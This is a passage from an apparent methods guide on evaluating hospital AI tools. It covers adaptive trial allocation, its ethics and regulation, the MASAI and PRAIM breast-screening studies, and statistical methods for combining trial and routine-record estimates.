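Inverse weighting removes the bias, but ordinary confidence intervals can still be wrong. The second batch's response rate comes from 160 cases after a lucky start, with a standard error of 3.8 points, but from only 40 cases after an unlucky one, with a standard error of 7.5 points. Over many trials, the errors are a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, which does not follow the normal curve behind the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side. Hadad and colleagues note that this problem can persist even when every option keeps a minimum share, so a cap does not fully solve it.

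Their solution has two steps. First, analysts give every case a score for each format. Let e be the probability that the case would get the format, Y its outcome (1 for a prompt response, 0 otherwise) and m a prediction of the response rate from earlier cases. Then

score = m + (Y − m)/e if the case got the format, and score = m if it did not.

For example, if m is 0.35 and e is 0.2, a prompt response scores 3.6, a failure scores −1.4, and a case with the other format scores 0.35. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the response rate even if the prediction is poor, but a good prediction reduces the variance.

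Second, analysts take a weighted average of the scores. In the simplest version, each score's weight is proportional to √e, which gives less influence to the highly variable scores from periods when a format was rare. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/e and its squared weight is proportional to e, so each case adds about the same amount to the variance of the weighted sum, whether the format started well or badly. The estimate divided by its standard error then approaches a normal distribution as the trial grows. Because the weights depend on earlier results, some bias remains in small trials, as the table shows, but it disappears in large ones.

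Hadad and colleagues tested the method in simulated trials with three options and up to 100,000 cases. Ordinary intervals around simple averages contained the true value far too rarely when the options were similar or identical. The weighted intervals had roughly the right coverage, even though the worst option received only about 50 cases in some of the longest trials. A more complex weighting scheme, designed for Thompson sampling, gave narrower intervals than weighting by √e.

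The method has conditions that a hospital needs to plan for:

- The software must record the probability behind every assignment.
- An option's share may shrink during the trial, but not too quickly.
- The analysis must take place at a time fixed in advance.
- Outcomes must not drift.

The last condition is needed because the weights do not fully correct for drift. In the two-batch example, the low-risk batch gets 39% of format A's weight and 56% of format B's, which leaves a false difference of 0.7 points. Using the same weights for both formats would remove it. Hadad and colleagues suggest that weighting the difference directly may be more robust to drift, although separate weights gave more power in their simulations.

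A hospital that wants to check the results at any time can use confidence sequences instead. These intervals remain valid whenever the trial stops and don't require known assignment probabilities, but they are usually wider. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends normal confidence intervals to trials whose allocation also depends on the patient's characteristics, such as a trial that learns to use one format for surgical patients and another for medical ones. Its intervals are only approximate in trials of limited size, and they require every option to keep some chance of selection.

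### Late outcomes, few wards and clinicians who learn

Adaptive trials need software to assign options during ordinary care and return results quickly. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, has developed part of this infrastructure through the rapid randomised tests that Horwitz and colleagues described in 2019. To run adaptive trials, a hospital with such a programme would also need software to update and record the allocation probabilities. The safe micro-randomisation that Joshi and colleagues propose would need much the same systems.

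Slow outcomes leave little time to adapt. If a hospital sends 20 alerts a day and measures deaths at 30 days, it will have enrolled about 600 patients before it has complete results for the first day. In a trial of 800 patients, adaptation could affect only the last 200. The software should wait 30 days before counting any patient. Deaths can be recorded immediately, but survival can't be confirmed until day 30, so counting deaths as they occur would make a format look dangerous simply because many patients had recently received it.

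Researchers can count prompt responses to alerts within hours, which makes them a convenient basis for allocation. However, a louder alert might get faster responses to false alarms and distract staff from other patients. A reasonable compromise is to adjust allocation using prompt responses, guarantee each format a minimum share of the allocation, and judge the formats by deaths or complications at the end.

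Having few clusters is a harder problem than slow outcomes. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled for 12 weeks, so outcomes at two weeks would have come early enough to adapt the allocation. But it randomised only 103 clinical officers, and changing the allocation would have meant giving the tool to some officers and taking it away from others midway through the trial.

With ten wards, an 80:20 split leaves only two in the smaller group. Even with thousands of patients per ward, the standard error of the comparison would be about 25% larger than with five wards in each group, and the result would depend heavily on what else happened on those two wards. The allocation software also has to account for clustering. If the 200 alert cases came from randomised wards and the design effect was 2, they would provide only as much information as 100 independent cases. The probability that format B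 is better would fall from 93% to about 85%, so software that ignored the clustering would shift the allocation too far.

Adaptive allocation can also go wrong when clinicians' responses to an alert format change with familiarity. Suppose staff respond promptly to 45% of alerts in a new format during its first week, because it is unfamiliar, but to only 30% later. The old format stays at 35%. An adaptive rule would at first assign most cases to the new format, even though it will soon perform worse. Conversely, a format that takes practice starts badly and receives fewer cases, so clinicians never get the practice they need to use it well.

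Hospitals can reduce both errors by letting staff practise before results count, changing the allocation rarely and guaranteeing each format a minimum share. Analysts should also report the difference in each period.

### Using routine data to steer allocation

Hospitals often have routine records of a tool's use before a trial starts. The simplest way to use them is as the prior for Thompson sampling, and Maxfield and colleagues describe being able to use existing data this way as an advantage of many bandit methods. But using the records without allowing for confounding can do harm. Suppose they show prompt responses to 300 of 1,000 alerts in format A and 400 of 1,000 in format B. With this prior, the software would assign a probability of more than 99.9% to B being better and would almost never try A, so the trial could not show whether confounding caused the difference.

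The hospital could instead count each 1,000 records as only 20. The first case would then have about a 74% chance of getting format B, and the trial's own results would soon outweigh the records. How much to discount the records depends on how biased they are likely to be. If the final analysis uses only the trial's randomised comparisons, poor records will make the trial use more patients than necessary but won't bias the estimate.

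Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design*, use routine data more ambitiously. Their method, R-Design, estimates how the effect of a treatment varies between patients. It divides the effect for patients with characteristics x into two parts:

true effect(x) = effect in routine data(x) + correction(x).

A model first learns the routine part from the records, and the researchers then leave that part unchanged. They use the trial only to learn the correction for confounding.

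Using a trial to correct estimates from routine records can require far fewer patients than estimating the effects from the trial alone, if the correction is simpler than the effect. Suppose a hospital divides its patients into four equal groups by severity, and the true effects of an alert on mortality are 0, −2, −5 and −3 percentage points. Confounding adds 2 points in every group, so the records show +2, 0, −3 and −1. Without the records, a trial would have to estimate four effects, each from a quarter of its patients, but with them it would need to estimate only one correction, −2, from all its patients. The variance of that correction would be about a quarter of the variance of each group's estimate.

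After each batch, R-Design estimates how much one more outcome from a given kind of patient, treated or untreated, would reduce uncertainty about the correction. It prioritises the most informative combinations of patient type and treatment, with some randomness so that each batch contains a variety of patients. If the aim is to measure effects, the method focuses on corrections that are uncertain and matter for the hospital's population. If the aim is to decide whom to treat, it focuses on patients whom the treatment might either help or harm. For example, a group with an estimated effect of −6 ± 2 points needs few further patients, while a group at −0.5 ± 2 needs more.

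Gao and colleagues compared 15 combinations of an estimation method and a rule for selecting patients on simulated data. Two versions of their own rule had the best average ranks. All seven combinations that corrected a model trained on routine data outperformed the three that pooled reweighted routine data with trial data and the five that used trial data alone. This suggests that starting from a model trained on routine data contributed more than the selection rule.

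Their rule also performed best on two benchmarks based on real trials, one of a programme for infants and one of HIV drugs. The researchers had left out some participants non-randomly to imitate a biased sample. A different version of the rule did best on each benchmark, so a hospital could not be sure in advance which to use.

R-Design assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would benefit equally in routine care and in the trial. This would be false if trial staff received extra training or knew that researchers were watching their responses. It also assumes that there is no interference, and that the trial can include every kind of patient in the target population and assign them either option.

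The expected savings depend on the correction varying smoothly between patients. Gao and colleagues argue that confounding often varies smoothly, and give clinical guidelines as an example. That seems doubtful for many hospital tools, because guidelines and alerts often change care abruptly at a threshold. If staff act differently once a score reaches 65, confounding may also jump there, and the correction may be as hard to learn as the effect itself. R-Design also selects patients from a pool of candidates, whereas a ward has to take patients in the order they deteriorate. A hospital could still use the method to choose the option for each arriving patient, but it would lose some of the advantage.

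### The ethics of changing the odds

Supporters of adaptive allocation argue that a trial should use its results so far to help its own participants. Under an equal split, half of the last patients still get the option that looks worse. Patients have reason to prefer an adaptive trial if it gives them a better chance of getting the superior option.

London examines the main objection to adaptive randomisation, made by the clinical researcher Saxman. Trials traditionally require equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which option is better. Saxman argues that the first change in the allocation ends equipoise, because the researchers now favour one option but still assign patients to the other. Saxman also considers the design unfair to people who enrol early, since they "bear more of the risk and burdens of the study" than those who enrol later.

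In reply, London distinguishes two meanings of equipoise. If it means that one person thinks the options are equally likely to be better, almost any early result will end it, even in a trial with a fixed allocation. But Benjamin Freedman's idea of clinical equipoise requires only honest disagreement among expert clinicians, and a patient may receive any option that some informed group of experts would recommend. London argues that if each option is acceptable on its own, assigning them with odds of 80:20 is no less acceptable than 50:50. As evidence accumulates, some experts change their minds sooner than others, so the trial can continue until no reasonable group still recommends the weaker option.

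This reply is a persuasive answer to the claim that unequal odds are wrong in themselves. It also rules out even a small chance of receiving an option that no expert would recommend. London acknowledges that it is difficult to decide when a minority view has stopped being reasonable, and this may be harder for a new version of an algorithm that few clinicians have used. Randomising between two alert formats raises little concern if both meet the hospital's usual standard.

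Adaptive allocation can give fewer trial patients the worse option, but an unequal split between two options requires a larger trial, which weakens the practical case for it. Suppose a trial needs 100 patients per option with an equal split. With an 80:20 split, it would need about 313 patients for the same precision, of whom 63 would get the worse option. That spares 37 patients, but the trial takes over 50% longer, and patients elsewhere may get the worse option in the meantime. However uneven the split, at least 50 patients must get the worse option to maintain the same precision. Adaptive allocation is therefore easiest to justify when the trial includes a large share of the patients the decision will affect, or when it compares several options and can drop the bad ones quickly.

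### The regulatory position

E20 comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. On 25 June 2025, the council endorsed a draft for consultation. The FDA issued it in September 2025 as non-binding draft guidance, marked as not for implementation. The council's June 2026 assembly finalised a different text, an annex to its good clinical practice guideline, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*.

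The draft concerns trials meant to confirm that a medicine works, so it does not directly govern a hospital's test of an alert, but its statistical advice still applies. Researchers should specify and justify the allocation rule in advance, explain how they will handle drift and control false positives, and limit the number and complexity of changes. They should also make sure that enough patients get an option that is slightly less effective but may be safer. The draft discourages deterministic rules, such as repeating an option after a success and switching after a failure, because staff could predict the next assignment.

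Researchers should also hide the current allocation odds where they can, because the odds reveal which option is performing better. This is difficult with alert formats, since a nurse who sees format B four times out of five can guess that it is doing better and may start to take format A less seriously.

In comments to the European Medicines Agency, companies and industry groups objected that researchers would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The extra justification seems reasonable for a trial comparing two options, where an equal split is usually close to the most precise design and much easier to analyse. It is harder to defend for a trial that only drops the worst of several versions at one planned interim analysis.

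## Comparing and pooling trial and routine estimates

A hospital that has a small trial and a large set of routine records can report two estimates of a tool's effect or combine them into one. The combined estimate usually has a much smaller variance, but it takes on part of any bias in the routine estimate. Before combining them, analysts need to check that both estimates are of the same effect.

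### Aligning the estimates

Two unbiased studies can disagree because they estimate different effects. Suppose a trial finds that access to a tool lowers mortality by 2 percentage points, while in routine records mortality is 4 points lower among patients for whom staff used it. If staff with access used the tool for half their patients, and it did nothing for the rest, both estimates are correct, because a 4-point reduction in half the patients averages to 2 points across all of them. Analysts who attributed the gap to confounding would adjust an estimate that was already unbiased.

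Five features of the two studies should match:

- Patients: if the trial randomised patients at their first alert, the routine comparison should leave out everyone who never set off an alert. Reweighting can correct for recorded differences between the two groups, but not for kinds of patients that one study never included.
- Tool version: this includes the threshold as well as the software. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, describe a British screening programme in which the vendor's threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration reduced it to 13.0%.
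- Comparison: access against no access is a different comparison from use against non-use.
- Outcome: deaths within 30 days are not comparable with deaths before discharge, because a tool may change how long patients stay.
- Start of follow-up: both studies should start counting when a patient becomes eligible, for example at the first alert. If the routine analysis starts when staff open the score, patients who die before anyone opens it count as patients without the tool.

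Routine records often don't include patients treated with and without the tool during the same period. When a hospital launches the tool everywhere at once, the earlier records cover only patients treated without it and the later records cover only patients treated with it. Adjusting for age or severity cannot create overlap between the two groups.

Some analysts instead add patients from before the tool's launch to the trial's control group. Suppose 80 of 1,000 trial patients die with the tool and 100 of 1,000 without it, a difference of −2 percentage points. The hospital also has 10,000 patient records from before the launch, when care was worse and 12% of patients died. Adding these records brings the control group to 1,300 deaths among 11,000 patients, or 11.8%, and changes the estimated effect to −3.8 points. Analysts can see a sign of this problem by comparing the trial's controls with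 the earlier patients, because mortality is 10% in the first group and 12% in the second, a gap of about twice its standard error.

### MASAI and PRAIM

Two large studies of AI in breast screening, one randomised and one not, ran at almost the same time. The randomised one was the Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). After each woman's mammogram, software randomly assigned the images to reading with or without AI. Two radiologists read every examination in the control group. In the AI group, the Transpara system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks around suspicious areas only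 at the end of their reading.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German study, PRAIM, which followed 12 screening sites where two radiologists still read every examination. For each examination, each radiologist chose whether to use a viewer with an AI system called Vara MG. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

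| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 in Sweden, mostly aged 40–74 | 461,818 in Germany, aged 50–69 |
| Who decided on AI | random assignment | each radiologist |
| Comparison | assignment to AI against two readers without it | at least one reader using AI against neither |
| Tool | Transpara 1.7.0 | Vara MG, AI models updated three times |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 against 5.0 | 6.7 against 5.7 after adjustment |
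| Relative difference (95% confidence interval) | +29% (9 to 51) | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Women recalled for tests per 1,000 | 20.9 against 19.4 | 37.4 against 38.3 after adjustment |

Confounding in PRAIM was strong and partly visible. During the study, Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and mixing viewers made it awkward for radiologists to discuss suspicious cases with each other. The AI group therefore had too many women without cancer. Eisemann and colleagues called this "severe selection bias" and changed their analysis plan.

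They could partly correct for it because the software had scored every examination, including those that radiologists read without seeing the result.

| Software's tag | Cancers found with AI | Cancers found without AI |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 20 of 154,891 (0.1 per 1,000) | 25 of 107,164 (0.2 per 1,000) |
| not normal | 1,659 of 105,848 (15.7 per 1,000) | 1,177 of 93,915 (12.5 per 1,000) |
| all | 1,679 of 260,739 (6.4 per 1,000) | 1,202 of 201,079 (6.0 per 1,000) |

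In the raw figures, radiologists found only 8% more cancers with AI. If both groups had the same mix of tags as the whole study, the detection rates would have been 6.9 per 1,000 with AI and 5.6 without, a difference of 23%. Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for which radiologists read the examination, using overlap weighting. This method gives most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, and little to those from radiologists who almost always or almost never used AI. With this adjustment, they estimated that radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI.

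The choice of radiologists had a larger effect on recalls. The raw rates were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Standardising for the tag alone widened the gap to 46.6 and 36.4, but the full analysis gave 37.4 with AI and 38.3 without. Much of the apparent increase evidently came from radiologists who recalled many women and also used AI often.

Some confounding may remain, because the tag has only two values and examinations without a normal tag vary widely. Among these, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger the alert, so the AI group may have contained slightly more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues ran a placebo analysis that kept the known reading behaviour but removed any effect of AI. They took the resulting difference of 0.8% (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 11.6) as evidence of no residual confounding. That conclusion is too strong,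 because the interval includes a bias more than half the size of the main result and the analysis covers only behaviour they knew about. Three of the researchers, including Bunk, worked for the company that makes Vara MG.

PRAIM found a smaller relative gain in cancer detection than MASAI, but chance alone could explain the difference. The ratio of detection rates with and without AI was 1.10 times as high in MASAI as in PRAIM, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.90 to 1.33. Confounding could also have reduced PRAIM's gain, if radiologists still tended to read the most suspicious cases without AI in ways the tag does not capture. It could instead have exaggerated the gain, if radiologists were better at finding cancer on the days or cases for which they chose AI.

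Other differences come from the design or the setting. Germany's recall rate was about twice Sweden's even among women whose radiologists did not use AI, so the AI tools cannot be the cause. For 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two readers used AI, which probably diluted the effect. MASAI reduced the number of readings by 44% because one radiologist replaced two for most women. PRAIM kept both readers, and its reported workload saving of 56.7% comes from a hypothetical scenario in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal.

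Weighting the two results by their precision would give a 21% increase in detection, with an interval from about 11% to 32%. But this figure averages the effect of replacing a reader with AI and the effect of assisting one, so it does not describe a way of working that a screening programme could adopt. Ciurescu and colleagues also keep the randomised trial separate from non-randomised studies, arguing that those studies show larger gains, as confounding would produce. This argument is weak, because the pooled increase in their non-randomised studies is 22%, below MASAI's 29%. The better reason for caution about PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use AI.

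Neither detection figure also measures how many cancers screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI was not more than 20% worse.

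In MASAI, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Even a 35% reduction in interval cancers would have meant only about 33 fewer. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or, in some cases, never have caused illness. PRAIM is larger, but it cannot make MASAI's estimate for interval cancers more precise until it has follow-up data on them.

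### When pooling reduces the error

Suppose now that two estimates do describe the same effect. A trial shows that a tool changes mortality by −2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. Routine data show −4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The usual way to combine them is

pooled estimate = (1 − w) × trial + w × routine, with w = Vₜ ÷ (Vₜ + Vᵣ),

where Vₜ and Vᵣ are the variances of the trial and routine estimates. Here Vₜ is 2.25 and Vᵣ is 0.25, so w is 0.9. The routine data get 90% of the weight, and the pooled estimate is −3.8 points with a standard error of 0.47.

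That standard error assumes that the routine estimate is unbiased. If it has a bias b, the mean squared error of the pooled estimate is

w²b² + VₜVᵣ ÷ (Vₜ + Vᵣ).

If the true effect is −2 and confounding has added −2 to the routine estimate, the pooled estimate has a mean squared error of 0.81 × 4 + 0.225 = 3.47. Its root mean squared error is 1.86 points, compared with 1.5 for the trial alone, so the hospital would have done better to leave its routine records out of the estimate.

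Pooling reduces the error only if the bias is smaller than about 1.6 points. Setting the formula equal to Vₜ and solving for b gives

b² = Vₜ + Vᵣ,

and Vₜ + Vᵣ is also the variance of the gap between the two estimates. The largest bias that pooling can tolerate is therefore always one standard error of that gap, here 1.58 points. This is awkward, because a gap of one standard error is just what chance tends to produce. The data are least able to reveal the bias near the point where it starts to matter.

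### Testing for a gap

An analyst might use test-then-pool, which means testing whether the two estimates differ and pooling them only if the difference is not statistically significant. In the example, the 2-point gap is 1.26 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the analyst would pool. But if the routine data had a bias of 2 points, the test would detect it only 24% of the time.

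To raise that to 80%, the trial would need to be almost nine times as large. Its standard error would then be about 0.5 points, and the hospital would have little need for the routine data. Reporting the likely size of the bias is more informative than reporting the test result. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from −5.1 to +1.1 points, which is too wide to show that the two sources agree.

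More elaborate methods, known as falsification tests, check for disagreement in several places. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (Hussain, Oberst and colleagues, 2022) starts with several routine estimates, which may come from different hospitals or analyses. It compares each with the trial in groups of patients that both sources cover, discards those that disagree, and reports an interval wide enough to cover all the remaining estimates. The method's guarantee holds only if at least one of the original estimates is sound.

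Comparing trial and routine estimates within groups of patients can reveal biases that cancel out in the average. Suppose the trial and the records each cover four equal groups, and the bias is +4 points in two groups and −4 in the other two. The average bias is zero, so a test of the average effect would reject only 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A joint test of all four groups would detect the problem about half the time. But if the bias is −2 points in every group, the joint test detects it only 14% of the time, compared with 24% for the test of the average. Analysts should choose the groups by where they expect confounding to differ.

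A significant gap still has more than one possible cause. Harsh Parikh, Morucci and colleagues (2023), in *A Double Machine Learning Approach to Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, test for confounding in the records and for trial effects that do not carry over to the patients in the records. If only one of these problems is present, their method can still estimate the effect correctly, provided the analyst knows which one it is, but a wrong choice biases the estimate. A hospital that finds a gap therefore needs to find out how staff decided to use the tool, as Eisemann and colleagues did by talking to radiologists.

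### Choosing how much to borrow

Test-then-pool uses all the routine data or none. Other methods reduce the weight of the records gradually as the two estimates move apart.

Cheng and Cai (2021), in *Adaptive Combination of Conditional Average Treatment Effects Based on Randomized and Observational*, choose the weight by balancing variance against a penalty for disagreement. In a simplified version with a single effect, the analyst picks the w that minimises

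(1 − w)²Vₜ + w²Vᵣ + λ × w × gap².

The first two terms are the variance of the combined estimate. The third penalizes weight on the routine data more heavily as the gap widens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the routine data get 50% of the weight when λ = 0.5, and the combined estimate is −3.0. When λ = 1, they get 10% and the combined estimate is −2.2. If the gap is wide enough, w is exactly zero and the method discards the routine data.

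Cheng and Cai choose λ by fitting the method on one part of the data and checking it against the trial estimate in another. This check will be noisy if the trial is small. They prove that as the data grow, the method discards a biased routine estimate and weights an unbiased one efficiently. The proof assumes that the bias stays the same size while the standard errors shrink, so it is more reassuring about large biases than about a bias no larger than the trial's standard error. Cheng and Cai also suggest a more cautious standard error that includes the observed gap. With a weight of 50%, this raises the standard error in the example from 0.8 to 1.3 points.

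In Bayesian borrowing, the analyst states in advance how large the bias might be, for example by assuming that it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The routine estimate then has a variance of Vᵣ + s² instead of Vᵣ, and the same weighting formula applies.

| Assumed standard deviation of the bias | Weight on routine data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
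| 0 points | 90% | −3.8 | −4.7 to −2.9 |
| 1 point | 64% | −3.3 | −5.0 to −1.5 |
| 2 points | 35% | −2.7 | −5.1 to −0.3 |
| 4 points | 12% | −2.2 | −5.0 to 0.5 |
| no borrowing | 0% | −2.0 | −4.9 to 0.9 |

Whether the interval excludes zero depends on s, a judgement about confounding that the two estimates provide little information about. An analyst who had seen the results could choose s to get a significant benefit. The analyst should therefore set s before seeing the trial's results, using outside evidence such as earlier comparisons of trials and records for similar tools.

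The power prior, another Bayesian approach, counts each routine patient as a fraction of a trial patient. Here, setting s to 2 points has the same effect as counting 100 routine patients as about six trial patients.

A robust mixture prior lets the amount of borrowing depend on the results. Suppose the analyst gives a 50% chance to the routine estimate being unbiased and a 50% chance to it being irrelevant, in which case the effect has a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. After a trial result of −2 points, the probability that the routine estimate is unbiased rises to 75%, even though the two estimates are 2 points apart. This happens because the second possibility spreads its predictions so widely that a trial result within 2 points of the routine estimate favours borrowing. Had the trial shown +2 points, the probability would have dropped below 1%. The prior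 therefore protects against large conflicts between the estimates, but not against moderate bias, which is the most likely to go unnoticed.

### Using differences between groups of patients

Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, work with estimates for several groups of patients at once. Their method moves every trial estimate towards the corresponding routine estimate by a common fraction. In one version, with groups of equal importance, that fraction is

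sum of the trial estimates' variances ÷ sum of the squared gaps,

up to a maximum of 1. If the gaps are no larger than chance in the trial would produce, the fraction is close to 1 and the routine estimates dominate. Larger gaps reduce it.

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, use the trial to learn the confounding instead. Their method has four steps:

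1. Use the routine data to predict the effect for each kind of patient.
2. Give each trial patient a value that equals the effect on average. With equal randomisation, this is twice the outcome for a patient with the tool and minus twice the outcome for a patient without it.
3. Subtract the routine prediction from this value, and fit a simple model that relates the difference to the patient's characteristics. This model estimates the correction for confounding.
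4. Add the correction to the routine predictions.

R-Design, the method for choosing trial patients described by Gao and colleagues, uses the same split into a routine effect and a correction. The table compares shrinkage with the simplest correction, a single number for all patients. Each of the table's four groups contains a quarter of the trial patients and a quarter of the records from the earlier example, so each trial estimate has a standard error of 3 points and each routine estimate has a standard error of 1 point.

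| Severity | Trial | Routine data | Shrinkage | Constant correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | +4 | −2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| second | −3 | −4 | −3.7 | −2 |
| third | −8 | −6 | −6.6 | −4 |
| highest | −1 | −4 | −3.2 | −2 |
| average | −2 | −4 | −3.4 | −2 |

The trial variances add up to 36 and the squared gaps between the trial and routine estimates to 50, so shrinkage moves each trial estimate 72% of the way to the routine one. Cheng and Cai report that Rosenman and colleagues' estimators have a lower mean squared error than the trial estimates alone. This result applies to the total error over all the groups and, when the groups are equally precise, requires at least four of them. It doesn't guarantee a lower error for the average effect across groups.

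Suppose confounding lowers the routine estimate by 3 points in every group, and the method moves each trial estimate halfway toward the routine one. The root mean squared error for each group falls from 3.0 to 2.2 points, but the error for the average across groups rises from 1.5 to 1.7. This is because the bias from confounding has the same direction in every group, so averaging doesn't cancel it out. Shrinkage is therefore more useful to a hospital deciding which patients should get alerts than to one deciding whether to buy the tool.

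The constant correction keeps the differences between groups from the routine data and takes the average from the trial. If the confounding is constant, the standard error for each group falls from 3.0 to about 1.7. The average remains −2 with a standard error of 1.5. The routine data add nothing to it because, as Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) explain in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, estimating the bias as the difference between the two estimates and then subtracting it from the routine estimate gives back the trial estimate.

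Kallus and colleagues' approach depends on the correction having the assumed form. If confounding is strong only among the sickest patients, a constant correction will be wrong in every group. A more flexible correction avoids this, but analysts then have to estimate more numbers from the trial data, and much of the gain disappears. The approach is a good choice only when analysts know roughly how staff decided which patients to use the tool for.

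### What adaptation cannot achieve

All these methods are designed to use the routine data when the bias is small and ignore them when it is large, even though the size of the bias is unknown. Chen and colleagues worked out how well any method can do this, judging methods by their worst performance over all biases up to some limit B (a minimax criterion).

If the analyst knows B, a simple rule is close to the best possible. Pool the estimates if B is below the trial's standard error, and otherwise use the trial alone. The mean squared error of this rule is then at most

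VₜVᵣ ÷ (Vₜ + Vᵣ) + the smaller of Vₜ and B².

Up to a constant factor, no method can improve on this in the worst case.

Analysts who don't know B can still come close to that performance for point estimates by using anchored thresholding, a method from Chen and colleagues. It estimates the bias as the smallest value reasonably compatible with the gap. In the example, the gap is 2 points. Allowing one standard error (1.58 points) for chance gives an estimated bias of 0.42 points and changes the pooled estimate from −3.8 to −3.4. The table gives the root mean squared error of several methods for different true biases, using the standard errors in the example.

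| Method | No bias | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trial alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| precision weighting | 0.47 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 3.63 | 7.22 |
| test-then-pool | 0.89 | 1.29 | 1.90 | 2.23 | 1.51 |
| anchored thresholding | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 1.99 | 2.07 |
| Bayesian, s = 2 points | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.71 | 2.94 |

Every method that improves on the trial estimate when the bias is small does worse than the trial for some larger bias. Test-then-pool does worst when the bias is around 3 or 4 points, which is large enough to distort the estimate but small enough to pass the test fairly often. The error of anchored thresholding never exceeds about 2.1 points, however biased the records are. The Bayesian method does well if the bias is about as large as the analyst expected, but badly if it is much larger.

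Confidence intervals are a harder problem. Chen and colleagues prove that an interval which stays valid for every bias up to B must be about as wide when the bias is zero as when it is B. In the example, the true effect might be −4 and the trial unlucky, or it might be −2 and the records confounded. Both explanations fit the data, so a valid interval has to include both values even if the records happen to be free of confounding, and only knowledge from outside the data can narrow it.

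For instance, an analyst who is confident that the bias is at most 1 point can extend the pooled interval by 1 point at each end, giving −5.7 to −1.9 points, compared with −4.9 to 0.9 for the trial alone. If the bias could be as large as 2 points, the extended interval would be as wide as the trial's, so including the records would not improve precision.

The theorem concerns the order of magnitude of the interval's width, so modest improvements remain possible, and it assumes a simple model with normally distributed outcomes. But it does rule out the most attractive result these methods could offer, an interval much narrower than the trial's that remains valid whatever the confounding. If a study reports such an interval after adaptive pooling, the added precision comes from an assumption about bias, and readers should check where the study states it.

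### Prognostic scores

Routine data can also make a trial more precise without contributing to the estimate of the effect. Analysts use records from before the launch to train a model that predicts each patient's outcome without the tool. They apply it to every trial patient, using only information from before randomisation, and include the resulting prognostic score in the trial analysis:

outcome = a + b × assignment + c × score + error.

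The estimated effect is b. The records that contain only untreated patients, which are so awkward for pooling, are exactly what this model needs.

The score corrects for chance differences between the groups. Suppose mortality is 2 percentage points lower with the tool, but the patients assigned to it happened to have an average predicted risk 0.5 points higher. If c is 0.8, the adjusted effect is −2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −2.4 points.

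A confounded or outdated model does not bias this comparison in a trial of reasonable size. Random assignment is unrelated to the score, so any error in the predictions is the same on average in both groups. If the score is useless, c will be close to zero and the result will hardly change. With pooling, by contrast, an error in the routine data directly affects the estimate.

If the score explains a share R² of the variation in outcomes, adjusting for it reduces the variance of the effect estimate by roughly that share. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² is often low even for an accurate model. In the earlier example of cardiac arrests, the AUROC without alerts was 0.85, but the score explains only about 20% of the variance. Adjusting for such a score improves precision about as much as enrolling 25% more patients, and would reduce the standard error in the pooling example from 1.5 to 1.34 points.

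This gain is far smaller than the 0.47 that pooling appears to offer. Chen and colleagues rightly object that such adjustment does not use observational data to their full potential. But it requires no assumptions about confounding, so it is usually the better choice for a hospital's main analysis of a trial. Pooled estimates are more useful as a secondary analysis, calculated under a range of assumptions about the bias.

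If researchers randomise whole wards, the score helps mainly by predicting differences between wards, so a model that ranks patients well within a ward may add little. If the trial reports an odds ratio, adjusting for a strong predictor changes the quantity being estimated, so analysts should convert the result to a risk difference for the whole trial population.

### What regulators accept

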